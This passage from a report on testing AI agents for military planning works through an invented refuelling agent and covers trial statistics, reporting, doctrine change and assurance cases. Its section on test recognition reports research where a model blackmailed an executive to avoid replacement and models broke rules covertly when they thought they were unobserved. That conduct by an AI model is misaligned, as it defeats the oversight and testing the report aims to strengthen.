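More solutions to the same 20 problems would hardly help. The equivalent number of independent solutions can never exceed 20/ρ, so at a correlation (ρ) of 0.1, even six million solutions would be equivalent to at most 200 independent ones.

The DASH correlation isn't public. Mustahsan and colleagues measured the same kind of correlation for agents answering research questions, with 64 attempts at each question for most models, and found values from 0.30 to 0.77. If the DASH tools fell in that range, the 6,000 solutions would be equivalent to between 26 and 65 independent ones. This estimate is rough, because a tool that writes 300 variations on one plan in a single session may repeat itself more than an agent that starts afresh each time.

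A high correlation means that an officer can expect much the same result from the agent tomorrow, but also that another run of the same problem gives a tester almost no new information. When the total number of runs is fixed, Mustahsan and colleagues recommend adding problems before adding repeats. In their example, where problems differ much more than repeated runs do, 100 problems with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten problems with 40 runs each. Testers still need some repeats to distinguish an erratic agent from one that always fails the same problems.

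### Thirteen steps in a row

The best tool at DASH 3 scored 97% on one of the Air Force's 13 planning steps. If all 13 steps were 97% reliable, their failures were independent and any failure ruined the plan, the whole process would succeed about 67% of the time (0.97¹³). To reach 90% overall, each step would have to succeed 99.2% of the time.

How often the whole process succeeds depends heavily on whether its steps fail on the same problems. It would succeed 97% of the time if all 13 steps failed on the same hard problems, but only 61% of the time if no two steps failed on the same one. People may also catch mistakes between steps. If the steps failed independently and people caught half the mistakes, the process would succeed 82% of the time. Only a test of the whole chain can show which of these figures is closest to the truth, and that test should record where each failure began.

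### More runs from simulation, and a few live ones to check it

A simulation can supply 299 runs overnight. It can repeat the loss of a base in fog, at noon or with half the fuel, and it can sink the fleet without disrupting the troops' training. But 299 runs of the same 20 problems have the same weakness as the DASH solutions, so the invented headquarters uses 299 different problems. If the agent makes no errors, the result supports an error rate below 1% for problems like those in the simulation. It provides no evidence about kinds of messages that the simulation never sends.

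Live runs are too few to estimate such a rate, but they can reveal a bad simulation. Before the live event, the planners write down the simulation's prediction, for example that 90% of plans will be executable. If only five of ten live plans are executable, the simulation is almost certainly wrong, because a true rate of 90% would produce five or fewer about once in 600 times. Seven of ten would prove little, since the same true rate would produce seven or fewer about 7% of the time.

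Analysts can get more from a live event by comparing its intermediate steps. One bad afternoon at an air base produces a single executable plan but perhaps 30 refuelling times and a dozen telephone calls. The planners can use these to correct the simulation, as they did with the officers' reading times.

Recordings of the live event are also useful. Richard and colleagues describe replay, in which testers save every outside response the agent received and feed those responses to a later run. Testers can then change one message and see what changes as a result. Replay fails when a new version of the agent makes a request that the old one never made, because the recording contains no response to it.

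### What to repeat after a change

All these calculations describe one version of the agent. When part of it changes, testers need to repeat enough of the work to learn whether the old results still hold. The invented headquarters uses this table:

| What changed | What the testers repeat |
|---|---|
| Language model | The whole simulation set and a day in shadow mode, then a new headquarters trial if officers see noticeably different plans |
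| Instructions (the prompt) | A sample of every kind of problem, with each request in several wordings, and every check against the authority table |
| Tool, such as the scheduling program | All problems that use the tool, including some where it crashes or answers late |
| Data source | Problems with missing, old and contradictory entries from that source, and the tests of access rights |
| Stored memory | The same problems with the memory empty, as it was at the last test, and as it is now |

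A better model doesn't improve every agent equally. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka moved three agents to a larger model from the same family, and one of them gained more than twice as much as the others. But if they had compared only one run on each model, the smaller model would have won 28% of the time. Small changes to instructions can also affect performance. The agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested mostly coped with broken tools and renamed data fields, but many did worse when somebody merely reworded the request.

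Changes in an agent's memory are hard to track because nobody announces them. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the agent, with the model, settings and starting memory that the testers approved. The headquarters periodically gives this copy a sample of the problems that the working agent receives. If their answers start to differ by more than the usual variation between runs, the accumulated memory is a likely cause. The copy may be hard to preserve when a company hosts the model, so a headquarters should ask in its contract for the old version to remain available.

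Rerunning a fixed set of problems can detect drift, a gradual change in behaviour, whatever its cause. The invented headquarters runs the same 40 problems five times each every week. Before relying on the set, the testers run it on ten days with nothing changed and find an average score of 90% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points. They investigate any weekly score below 87%. If the scores follow a normal distribution, chance alone will cause a false alarm about once in 44 weeks.

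They also look at individual problems, because new failures and new successes can cancel out in the total, as they partly did with the AI referees. A fixed set of problems also can't account for changes in the world. If the enemy starts attacking fuel lorries and none of the 40 problems includes such an attack, the score will stay at 90% while the agent becomes less useful in practice.

### Problems the developer hasn't seen

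The target wrecks at Ivy Sting were no longer a valid test once the software had been trained on them. Test problems can also leak through the agent's memory or through logs that the developer reads to repair a fault. The invented headquarters moves any leaked problem to the practice set, and it writes new problems for each gate. The 40 drift problems stay on a machine that the developer can't reach, and the testers report only the total.

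Hidden problems can still be too similar to the practice ones. The flight-delay agents could check their work against flights from 2006, and Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored them on a million other 2006 flights that no agent had seen. On flights from 2007, the agents' programs improved on the original by only a third as much. A refuelling agent that practises on one map with one team's idea of a missile attack may lose much of its advantage in the same way. The planners should therefore have different people write the test problems and set some of the problems in another region.

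Rabanser and colleagues recommend generating new variants automatically by renaming fields, reordering responses or injecting faults. This takes little effort and prevents an agent from looking up a published answer. But 500 variants of one template are closely related, so people need to keep adding new templates.

Testers can estimate how far a developer has fitted an agent to old problems by running it on old and new ones of similar difficulty. If an agent produces executable plans on 95 of 100 old problems and 80 of 100 new ones, the gap is more than three standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. The 80% is the figure to use when deciding whether the agent advances to the next stage.

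*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against choosing the best run after seeing the results. The best tool's score at DASH 3 needs caution for the same reason. In the flight-delay study, ten of the 312 runs had also broken the rules on using data, including the seven with the highest scores. Testers should reject such runs before ranking the rest.

Choosing the best of several attempts is legitimate if the headquarters would do the same in war. The researchers picked the best rule-abiding result of three attempts using data separate from the final test, and it was reliably better than a single attempt. If J-4 officers will always ask the refuelling agent for three plans and use the checking program to discard the bad ones, the trial should do the same and count the three plans as one attempt.

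## Reporting the results and changing doctrine

The hypothetical refuelling trial produces 144 plans, several thousand log entries and 30 officers' opinions of the agent. These help the next headquarters only once somebody uses them to change how officers work. That takes a series of reports, and the later ones may appear long after the participants have moved to other jobs.

### From the same-day review to the final report

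Real deadlines differ between headquarters, and planners should look for them in the directive for the particular exercise. The invented headquarters sets its own:

| Report | Due | Who is responsible | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| After-action review | The same day | The head observer | To establish what happened while people remember it |
| First impressions report | Five days after play | The head of the test team | To warn others about urgent faults |
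| Final report | 60 days | The analysts | To answer the criteria signed before play |
| Entry in a lessons database | 75 days | The J-4 section, with the lessons staff | To let other headquarters find the problem and the proposed remedy |
| Proposal for change | 120 days | The office that owns the doctrine, training or equipment | To get somebody to act |

An agent complicates the after-action review because officers can explain their own choices but can only guess at the agent's. When someone claims that the agent "thought" a base was safe, the head observer should show the log on screen and check which runway report the agent had read. Officers should write down what they remember before they see the log, since seeing it will probably change their memories.

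A same-day review can also spoil the next day's test. If a controller reveals on Monday that one fuel figure was false, every team will check its figures on Tuesday. The daily reviews in the invented trial therefore cover only equipment faults and the running of the event, and the teams don't discuss their plans until the sixth day is over. They learn less this way than they would if they heard the answers sooner.

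The first impressions report is written quickly, so its findings are less certain. It should describe any fault that could hurt someone using the same software now, but leave out estimates of how much the agent helped. Early figures tend to stay in briefing slides even after analysts have corrected them.

The final report presents the results for the signed criteria first and labels any other finding as one the analysts noticed afterwards. The developer may give written notice of factual errors but may not edit the text.

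### What a report on an agent must add

Because an agent can change while its product name stays the same, readers need to know the exact version, its settings and instructions, and the state of its memory. They also need to know where the data came from and who prepared it. The developer of the best tool at DASH 3 had cleaned up the tool's data, so a headquarters with untidy spreadsheets shouldn't expect the same 97%. The full action log belongs in an annex, and the main text should give totals for crashes, abandoned attempts and overrides by officers.

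The report should describe any unplanned human help, which is easy to leave out because everyone involved meant well. At Millennium Challenge 2002, such help made a decision aid look responsible for a raid that exercise control had set up. The report should also list untested conditions, since readers may otherwise assume that the agent can handle them.

This is the summary page for the invented trial:

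| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Fail: met the criteria on quality and authority, missed those on errors and speed |
| Version | Agent 2.3.1; model frozen on 2 March; temperature 0; memory cleared before every problem; instructions and tools in annex A |
| Data | Copies of the fuel, aircraft and runway databases; test staff spent 11 hours correcting base names, and all teams used the corrected copies |
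| Quality | 51 of 72 plans executable with the agent, 35 of 72 without |
| Errors | Teams passed on the false fuel figure in 5 of 18 attempts with the agent (limit: 3) and 1 of 18 without |
| Speed | Median saving of 39 minutes; 90% confidence interval 24 to 48, so a true saving of 30 or less remains possible |
| Authority | No forbidden action, and none without a required approval; full log in annex B |
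| Overrides | Officers rejected or changed 29 proposals; umpires judged 11 of the 29 sound |
| Failures | Two crashes, of 14 and 35 minutes; both attempts count |
| Unplanned help | On day 3 a controller prompted team D to telephone a base; without that attempt, errors with the agent are 5 of 17 |
| Not tested | Jammed telephones, two damaged bases at once, allied data, night shifts |

Two of these rows need explaining in the main text. An attempt without an executable plan counts as the full two hours, and more than half of the unassisted attempts ended that way, so their median is 120 minutes. The saving of 39 minutes therefore reflects better plans as well as faster work. Among the attempts that did produce an executable plan, the medians are 66 minutes with the agent and 84 without, a gap of only 18 minutes. That comparison is also imperfect, because teams with the agent solved some hard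 problems that the unassisted teams failed.

The errors row determines the verdict because the planners set the limit in advance, but it doesn't show whether the agent caused the errors. If the agent made no difference and the attempts were independent, a gap at least as wide as five errors to one would still occur about 18% of the time.

### A lesson identified and a lesson learned

*The NATO Lessons Learned Handbook* (2022), from NATO's Joint Analysis and Lessons Learned Centre (JALLC) in Lisbon, follows the writer Nick Milton in defining a "lesson identified" as a recommendation, based on analysed experience, that can help others do a task better. The handbook states that "A lesson is not learned until something changes in the way we operate", and it defines a "lesson learned" as a written record of a change that people or organisations have made as a result.

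The handbook's template for an observation has four parts. The J-4 section of the invented headquarters fills them in as follows:

- **Observation:** in five of 18 attempts, teams using the agent passed on a false fuel figure. In four of the five, nobody had telephoned the base, although the standing procedure requires it.
- **Discussion:** the agent's display marked the figure "confirmed". Officers took this to mean that someone had checked it, but it meant only that the database had answered.
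- **Conclusion:** the display probably led officers to skip the call.
- **Recommendation:** replace "confirmed" with the source and time of each figure, and don't let a plan go to J-3 until an officer has recorded the calls.

In NATO, a staff member submits an observation through an online portal, where somebody approves or rejects it. Analysts look for root causes and remedies, then identify a tasking authority, the person or office with the power to order the change. According to NATO JALLC (2022), that authority can approve the lesson or just note it. If it approves the lesson, it assigns the work to an "action body", which draws up a plan, carries it out, checks the results where required and reports back. The tasking authority changes the lesson's status from "identified" to "learned" only after these steps (NATO JALLC, 2022).

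The US programme has five phases: discovery, validation, resolution, evaluation and dissemination. The current instruction dates from December 2021, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Lessons Learned Program*. In the US, "validation" means checking that an observation is sound before anyone works on a remedy. NATO uses the word for a later step, checking the remedy, which the US calls "evaluation". A coalition headquarters that marks a lesson "validated" should say which meaning it intends.

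Both systems need someone responsible for each lesson. Under the NATO handbook, leaders approve lessons and assign tasks, lessons staff track progress, and the rest of the staff carry out the change. The handbook also criticizes many people in NATO for seeming to think that having lessons staff relieves them of the work. In the invented case, a lessons officer can follow up on the recommendation, but only the developer can alter the display and only J-4 officers can make the calls.

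A busy headquarters will want to skip the evaluation phase most. Suppose the developer changes the display, and teams then pass on a false figure in one of 18 attempts instead of five in 18. That is the same gap as before, and it could easily be luck. By the formula used earlier to size the trial, the planners would need about 43 attempts with each display to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement that large. Until they have run those attempts, the entry should stay "identified", even though the new display is already in use.

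### How a joint publication changes

The Joint Staff sorts possible remedies into doctrine, organisation, training, materiel, leadership and education, personnel, facilities and policy. The false fuel figure looks mainly like an equipment fault that also calls for a little training. If the headquarters rewrote doctrine instead, every officer in the force would have to work around one badly worded screen.

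If several headquarters find their staffs trusting figures from several different agents, however, joint doctrine may need to change. A commander can change a headquarters' own standing procedures with a signature, but revising a joint publication takes far longer because every service and combatant command has a say. After they and the Joint Staff's J-7 directorate agree to a revision, a lead agent (in this context an organisation, not software) takes charge of the text. Reviewers comment on the draft and grade each objection from administrative to critical. The writers resolve the objections they can and circulate another version, and eventually a senior officer signs it for the Chairman.

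An ordinary revision of a joint publication takes roughly 18 months, and the publication may then stay in force for several years. If a developer released a new model every three months, there would be six releases during the revision and 14 more over three and a half years in force. A publication that described how today's agent behaves would probably be out of date when it appeared.

Each rule should go in a document that is revised about as often as the rule's subject changes. A joint publication could require officers to check any figure a plan depends on against a source other than the agent, since that rule would make sense for any model. The headquarters' standing procedures would give the telephone number to call and the form to fill in, and the test report would record the errors that model version 2.3.1 makes.

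The Joint Staff also has two intermediate kinds of publication. A joint doctrine note circulates ideas without making them official doctrine, and a joint test publication sets out contested doctrine so that forces can try it before anyone approves it. The test publication seems well suited to doctrine on agents, since an exercise could test the text and the software together. Allied publications are usually even slower, because each member nation must decide whether to accept the text.

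The Pentagon has already revised its targeting doctrine to allow for AI, but the public can't see which experiments, if any, supported the change.

### The Fleet Problems, 1923 to 1940

Between the world wars, the US Navy ran the 21 original Fleet Problems, after which Swift named his own series. Large parts of the fleet fought mock battles against each other at sea. Each side's commander was given a mission and a force and made his own plan, while umpires ruled on the damage. Albert Nofi's history, *To Train the Fleet for War* (2010), describes the critiques that followed. Admirals had to explain their decisions, including any that had lost them a carrier, to a hall full of officers who had watched the events. The officers then argued about those decisions at length.

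In January 1929 aircraft carriers were still new, and most officers expected them to stay near the battleships, scouting ahead and correcting the battleships' gunfire. In Fleet Problem IX that month, the attacking side sent the carrier *Saratoga* on a wide sweep to the south with a single cruiser as escort. Before dawn the carrier launched about 70 aircraft at the Panama Canal. The umpires ruled that the aircraft had put locks out of action and that *Saratoga* had been sunk, so both supporters and sceptics of naval aviation could cite the exercise as evidence.

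Later fleet exercises tended to favour whichever carrier struck first, because one successful attack on a flight deck could ground all the other side's aircraft. The fleet changed its written tactical instructions for carrier aircraft accordingly, and by 1941 they treated enemy carriers as a priority target. Earlier practice had concentrated on supporting the battle line.

The Fleet Problems probably contributed a good deal to that change, but historians can't isolate their effect. The Naval War College was running its own games in the same years, aircraft were improving quickly, and pilots were learning to dive-bomb. The exercises also had no control group, and no two of them used the same ships and aircraft.

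The record has other gaps. Umpires worked out hits from tables of assumed accuracy, so an error in the tables would reappear in every critique. Nobody fired live torpedoes at the opposing fleet, and American submarines went to war in 1941 with torpedoes that often ran too deep or failed to explode. When the war began, officers still disagreed about whether to group carriers together or keep them apart.

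One lesson also remained only "identified", meaning that it was recognized but not acted on. During Fleet Problem XIX, in 1938, aircraft from *Saratoga* surprised Pearl Harbor, as Japanese carrier aircraft did in December 1941. The Navy had discovered the weakness, but the Army was responsible for defending the base, and the naval officers who openly discussed the exercise couldn't give the Army orders.

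### Task Force XXI, 1997

The US Army's Task Force XXI experiment is a closer precedent for AI agents, because it tested whether software and shared data would make a force fight better. In March 1997, a brigade of about 5,000 soldiers took more than 70 new systems to Fort Irwin. Computers in roughly a thousand vehicles showed crews where they and other friendly units were, and a radio network called the tactical internet carried the data. The brigade then fought the opposing force based there for about two weeks.

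Army leaders presented the event as a success and went ahead with plans to equip a whole division. But the independent evaluators found that fewer than a third of the digital messages reached their destination. They also found no compelling evidence that the brigade had become more lethal, harder to kill or faster in its operations. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) drew on these findings in two reports, both titled *Battlefield Automation*, in 1998 and 1999.

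The Army could reply that much of the equipment was still in prototype and that it had called the event an experiment, not a test. This reply has some merit because, in Kass's terms, the brigade could hardly use the new capability if most messages failed to arrive. The disappointing result is therefore poor evidence against digital command in general, and equally poor evidence for equipping a division.

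The design made a better answer unlikely. No second brigade fought the same battles without the computers, so evaluators could compare the results only with those of other units at other times. More than 70 systems also arrived at once, so even if there had been a large improvement, evaluators would not have known which systems caused it.

The independent reports were still useful because they gave a number the Army could try to improve. A headquarters testing an agent should likewise publish the share of messages and database queries that worked, alongside any claim about better decisions. If the share is low, readers will know that the trial barely tested the agent.

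### What the accountability office found in 2025

The Pentagon now runs experiments often enough to learn quickly from them, provided the results reach the people who need them. GAO's *Defense Command and Control*, published in April 2025, examined Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), an effort to let US and allied forces share data across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. The Pentagon requested more than $1.4 billion for it in the 2025 budget.

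The auditors looked at two series of experiments. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office runs the Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE) about every three months, using live data on operational networks. It had held 12 by the time of the audit. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps runs Scarlet Dragon about as often.

One GIDE effort joined two large data systems so that planners could see supply problems in a course of action as they drew it up. Previously, they had collected information separately from operations and logistics staffs and combined it in documents and slides. Some combatant commands adopted the new method. A team building the invented refuelling agent would want to know about this work before starting its own.

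GAO found that the organisers of the experiments had often gathered lessons, but that these had not spread widely across the department. The experiments also lacked common terms, guidance and principles. Officers from the XVIII Airborne Corps told the auditors that, without documented guidelines, other units would struggle to repeat what the corps had done. As a result, one command will probably spend months solving a problem that another has already solved.

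GAO recommended that the Secretary of Defense establish a way to consolidate lessons from experiments and real operations and share them across the department, and the department agreed. It only partly agreed with a separate recommendation for a framework to guide spending and measure progress, replying that an existing process for managing its portfolio of systems could serve that purpose as the process matured.

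The Watch (2026), a US Northern Command magazine, reported in April 2026 that CJADC2 had moved from experimentation to developing operational capabilities during 2025, with milestones in governance as well as technology. Those milestones could include better sharing of lessons. But in July 2026 GAO still listed all three of its recommendations as open, meaning it hadn't confirmed enough action to close them. The department may have done work that GAO hadn't yet reviewed.

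### What outsiders can check

Officials told GAO that the GIDE events had generally succeeded, but the evidence in the public report comes mostly from the organisations that took part. US Central Command credited methods from one event with a tenfold increase in the number of targets it could identify and act on in 24 hours. The report doesn't give the totals before and after the increase, or the share of targets that were correct. The XVIII Airborne Corps reported that 62 software updates in ten months had improved "software efficiency" by 600%, but this figure is hard to interpret without a definition of the term.

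The corps also mixed a measurement with a forecast. Its targeting team had processed 55 targets a day in support of a real operation, and officials believed that advanced AI could raise this to 5,000, or one every 17 seconds. If a person spent even two minutes on each target, the reviews would take 167 hours a day, or seven people working around the clock. A report should keep such forecasts separate from its results, because a hurried reader may remember only the larger number.

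Secrecy explains some of the gaps. A footnote in the GAO report mentions further positive examples that are classified, and most of the planning documents behind CJADC2 contain classified parts. The department has good reasons for some of this secrecy, but the same rules keep lessons from allies. The auditors heard of a database that was critical to cooperation between Australia, Britain and the United States but was marked as off limits to all foreigners. Officials told them such markings can be hard to change, even when everyone involved agrees that sharing would help.

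The organisation that ran an event usually writes the press release about it, and can choose the best of many figures without saying anything false. An outsider who sees only favourable figures can't tell whether unfavourable ones were classified, never measured, or left out because they were unwelcome. For DASH 2, a general speaking to reporters gave the more cautious account.

A military could release more without helping an enemy much. Before its trial, the invented headquarters publishes the number of attempts, the four subjects it will judge and a hash of the full test plan, which stays secret. A hash is a short code that a standard formula computes from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. After the trial, auditors with security clearance can recompute the hash to confirm that nobody rewrote the criteria, then compare the report with the logs.

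The public version of the result takes two sentences: "Six teams made 144 attempts, half of them with the agent. The agent met two of its four criteria and was returned for more work." The auditors confirm that the classified report supports this summary. An enemy would learn that an unfinished agent has faults, which he would have assumed anyway, but not that falsifying a fuel figure would exploit them.

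## What the results prove about real operations, and the decision to field

The invented headquarters returned its refuelling agent for more work. Suppose the developer then replaces the misleading "confirmed" label, version 2.4 meets all four criteria in a second trial, and the agent passes its gates at the live events. Someone must then decide whether officers may use it in a war. All the evidence comes from exercises, so the decision depends on how closely those exercises resemble a real operation.

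### The assurance case

An assurance case sets out that reasoning in writing. It consists of claims about a system, the evidence for them, and the argument that connects the two. The refuelling team might begin with this:

- **Claim:** the agent is fit to re-plan refuelling and airlift when a joint headquarters loses an air base in war.
- **Evidence:** the results of the second trial, the simulation runs and the logs from the live events.
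- **Argument:** the reasons to expect the agent and its staff to do in war what they did in the exercises.

Testers spend most of their effort on evidence, but Richard and colleagues are mainly concerned with the argument. A headquarters can have a clear claim and a thick file of honest results, yet no good reason to think that the results will hold outside the exercise. Evidence always comes from one version of a system, in certain conditions, on certain problems and by certain measures. Each of these has to resemble the real operation, and in the invented case none of them matches exactly:

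| What has to match | In the exercises | In the war |
|---|---|---|
| The system | Version 2.4, with its memory cleared before each problem | Version 2.6, with four months of memory |
| The conditions | One base lost, officers rested | Two bases lost in a night, officers awake for 30 hours |
| The problems | 24, written by exercise planners | Whatever the enemy does |
| The measure | An executable plan within two hours | Whether enough aircraft keep flying |

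Every result in the file could be correct and the claim could still be false.

People who have already made up their minds can also write a bad argument without noticing. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the independent review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He found that those involved widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the fleet had flown for more than 30 years. A headquarters could easily make the same mistake when it writes its argument after three successful exercises.

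### Eight assumptions behind military testing

Richard and colleagues screened 26 documents on testing AI and autonomous systems, mostly American, British and NATO, to find where the argument is likely to fail. They extracted 240 testing practices, asked what assumptions about the system under test each one relies on, and interviewed a dozen specialists. They identified eight assumptions in four groups, and argue that agents weaken all eight.

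| Group | What testers normally assume | Why an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Can testers specify the system? | Its behaviour falls into classes, so one example can stand for the rest | It puts together new actions as it pursues a goal |
| | Testers can decide its inputs in advance | It chooses which databases and sensors to consult |
| | The systems it connects to stay the same | It may gain new tools and helper agents after approval |
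| Is it stable? | Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | A small early difference can change every later step |
| | Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | Its memory grows while the version number stays the same |
| | Its objective stays fixed | It reorders its priorities as the situation changes |
| Can testers assess its parts separately? | A part behaves in the whole system much as it did alone | Its inputs now include whatever another agent writes |
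| Can people supervise it? | An operator understands it and has time to step in | It changes over time and may act faster than anyone can follow |

One of the paper's command scenarios shows how testing by class of behaviour can mislead. An agent tracks units across a theatre of war and proposes new tasks for them. It suggests moving a maintenance unit between support areas, and moving the unit that screens the main attack an hour before that attack begins. A tester who sorts proposals by type would count both as unit reassignments and might test only one. If the tester chose the maintenance move, the results would look fine, but the main force could still be left unprotected.

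Finer classes would help in that case, but testers can't list every class in advance. Suppose the refuelling agent has 12 permitted actions and takes five in a row, with repeats allowed. There are 12⁵, or 248,832, possible sequences. Most are harmless, but a few might combine permitted steps into something nobody intended, such as reserving parking at a second base for every tanker until no transport aircraft can land there.

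When an agent chooses its own inputs, it is also harder to isolate why its performance changed. Suppose testers close a base to see how the agent copes with one fewer runway, and the agent then stops querying that base's fuel database. If its plans get worse, the cause could be the lost runway or the missing fuel figures. Testers need a record of everything the agent read to tell the two apart.

The length of a test also matters. In Drinkall's simulated conflicts, where language models chose civilian targets, the models' average score for tolerance of civilian harm rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A tester who stopped after the early turns would have missed this increase. The models are old and worked without a staff, so the numbers don't transfer to a modern headquarters. But they are a good reason to let some exercises run long enough for an agent's behaviour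 to change.

The eight assumptions are probably best read as a list of where to look for problems. Richard and colleagues inferred the weaknesses from published descriptions of tests and agents rather than measuring them in an operational test. They acknowledge that classified programmes may have solved some of the problems, and that experienced testers may already use unpublished methods.

### Which claims the evidence can support

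On the public record, Richard and colleagues find no support for broad claims about how a whole system of agents will behave. They think that four narrower kinds of claim are within reach, provided the methods for testing them mature:

- **The agent is suitable for a limited mission.** The refuelling team could claim that it works after the loss of one base, while the telephones and databases are running.
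- **Testers can recognise a bad route to a good answer.** An agent might produce an executable plan after reading the wrong base's records, and get the right figure by luck. Testers would have to check the steps in the log as well as the plan.
- **Software blocks certain actions.** A separate program can stop the agent from sending orders, whatever the agent concludes.
- **The agent's results vary within a known range.** Testers would establish this by running the same problems many times.

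The team's original claim, that the agent is fit to re-plan in war, is too broad. Suppose the second trial produced 54 executable plans in 72 attempts with the agent. The evidence could then support a narrower claim: "After the loss of one base, with telephones working and J-4 officers confirming every fuel figure, teams using version 2.4 produce an executable plan within two hours on at least 60% of problems like those in the trial." An officer could use this claim to decide whether the trial covered the problem at hand.

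Even these narrow claims have weak points. The idea of a limited mission comes partly from driverless cars, whose makers specify the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself. Unlike the weather, an enemy can deliberately push an agent outside its limits. An enemy who learns that the agent depends on working telephones will cut the lines, so the claim also needs a rule for what the staff do when its conditions no longer hold.

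Checking an agent's steps is slow, so testers may want a language model to do it. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, while leaving its actions the same, raised an AI judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. A judge that sees only the actions would not be swayed by the reasoning, though it could still misread the actions. Blocking software can enforce an exact rule such as "never cancel a medical evacuation", but nobody has written one for "respect the commander's intent".

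The paper identifies supervision as a problem but doesn't assess whether current methods can solve it. That would require evidence from experiments on people, which the reviewed documents didn't cover. Testers also can't judge whether officers trust an agent too much until they know how well the agent performs. Richard and colleagues consider this the largest gap, and it weakens the usual reassurance about headquarters agents, that commanders remain in charge. Staffed exercises with planted errors can supply some of the missing evidence.

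### What no exercise reproduces

The players know that the enemy isn't going to kill anyone, and it is hard to predict which way this affects the results. An officer may accept the agent's risky plan more readily because no tanker crew will drown if it fails. In a war, the same officer may be exhausted and frightened, and read the plan less carefully. Observers can make people work through the night and measure the effect of fatigue, but they have no decent substitute for fear or for the deaths of colleagues.

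Officers from one's own side also play the enemy, except in a few exercises with foreign guests. They learned from the same manuals as the staff they are attacking and may have worked in the same headquarters. This can make them better than a real enemy at predicting what the staff will do, but worse at thinking like a foreign general who has different aims and will sacrifice different things. A real enemy may also have spent years getting into the networks that supply the agent's data, which no exercise team has time to do.

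Everyone knows when the exercise starts, and staff who are certain an attack will come that week watch the fuel figures more closely than they would in the ninth quiet month of a crisis. Planners can reduce this effect by setting a few unannounced problems during ordinary working weeks.

Finally, exercise messages usually carry the word "exercise" in their headings, as the invented agent's messages do. Human players soon stop noticing it, but a language model still processes it, and some models appear to behave differently when they detect a test.

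### Models that recognise tests

Needham and colleagues tested whether models can tell tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They asked models to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning that, given one test and one real conversation, it would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

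A model's recognition that it is being tested matters to a tester only if it affects the model's behaviour. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a model working in a fictional company learned that an executive planned to replace it, and had the means to blackmail him. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test. This doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference, since something else about a run could have influenced both the belief and the behaviour. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides better evidence. They altered the models' awareness of being tested, and found that raising it reduced covert rule-breaking while lowering it had the opposite effect.

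Apollo Research had the same difficulty in 2026, when it looked at an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 before the model's release in February. It saw so many references to testing in the model's reasoning that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's intentions without substantial further work.

These results matter more for some parts of a military trial than for others. A model that recognises a test of honesty can easily tell which answer is expected, but recognising a fuel-planning exercise can't make it much better at scheduling tankers. The refuelling trial's quality criterion is therefore fairly reliable. Its authority criterion is less so, because an agent might respect its limits only when it expects testers to read the log. No public evidence shows a military agent doing this, but the concern is reasonable because armed forces are building agents on commercial models from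 the same companies.

The invented headquarters checks for this on a computer with no outside connections, where unmarked messages can't mislead anyone. It gives the agent 250 problems with the exercise headings and 250 similar ones without them, using realistic names, dates and errors in both. The agent attempts a forbidden action once with the headings and nine times without. If the headings made no difference, a gap at least that wide in either direction would occur only about 2% of the time. The testers therefore discard the agent's clean record of staying within its authority in the marked exercises and rely on the blocking software until they find the cause.

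Running the agent in shadow mode during real operations would be a further check, because it would be reading genuine traffic. The agent might still infer that this could be a test, but it would have much less evidence for it.

### When several services bring their own agents

A live joint exercise may contain several agents, bought by different services and reading different data. In the paper's planning scenario, a main agent divides a campaign problem among three others, which work on supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each returns a sensible answer, but the combined plan fails because they assumed different timetables and different positions for the same forces. Testing any one agent alone would have found nothing wrong. Richard and colleagues add that staff officers used to check each other's assumptions when they coordinated in person, and the new arrangement removes those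 conversations.

The same thing can happen with fuel. In the invented joint exercise, an Air Force agent reads that a base has 400 tonnes and plans to use 250. A Navy agent reads the same figure and plans to use 220. Either plan alone would leave a comfortable margin, but together they need 470 tonnes. A shared record of reservations would prevent this conflict, as long as both agents write to it and neither works from an outdated copy.

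Agents can also pass errors to one another. Davidovic describes how one part of a data-fusion agent might tell the next part that the sensors are tracking trucks. With that context, the second part could decide that a radar reading of 45 miles per hour and a camera reading of 38 belong to the same vehicle. That would be correct if there were one truck, but if there were two, the commander's map would show only one, and the agents further along would have no reason to look for the other.

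According to Richard and colleagues, an error can gain authority each time an agent relays it. An Army agent might estimate that a road will reopen by noon, and an airlift agent might shorten this to "road open at noon". The refuelling agent could then count the fuel on the lorries as delivered. Checking each message's format wouldn't help, because all three are well formed.

Testers can trace how errors spread between agents by planting some. Suppose they put 20 false fuel figures into the Army agent's reports. The airlift agent repeats 12 of them, and the refuelling agent builds nine of those into its plans. A check between the first two agents could catch up to 12 errors before they spread. Labelling each figure with its source and time, as the staff's printed fuel sheet does, might stop some of them without a separate check.

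Testing models separately for safety can also miss security risks that arise when they are used together. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by using two models together, compared with less than 3% from either model alone. The attack was deliberate, so the figure has little to do with how often headquarters agents would go wrong by accident.

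Five agents form ten pairs and ten agents form 45, not counting larger groups. An annual live joint exercise can't test every combination, so the services would first need to connect their actual agents in a simulation. They would also need to know how much the combined results vary by chance. Richard and colleagues report that for seven of ten recent methods of coordinating agents, the claimed effect was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

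### The case for fielding on incomplete evidence

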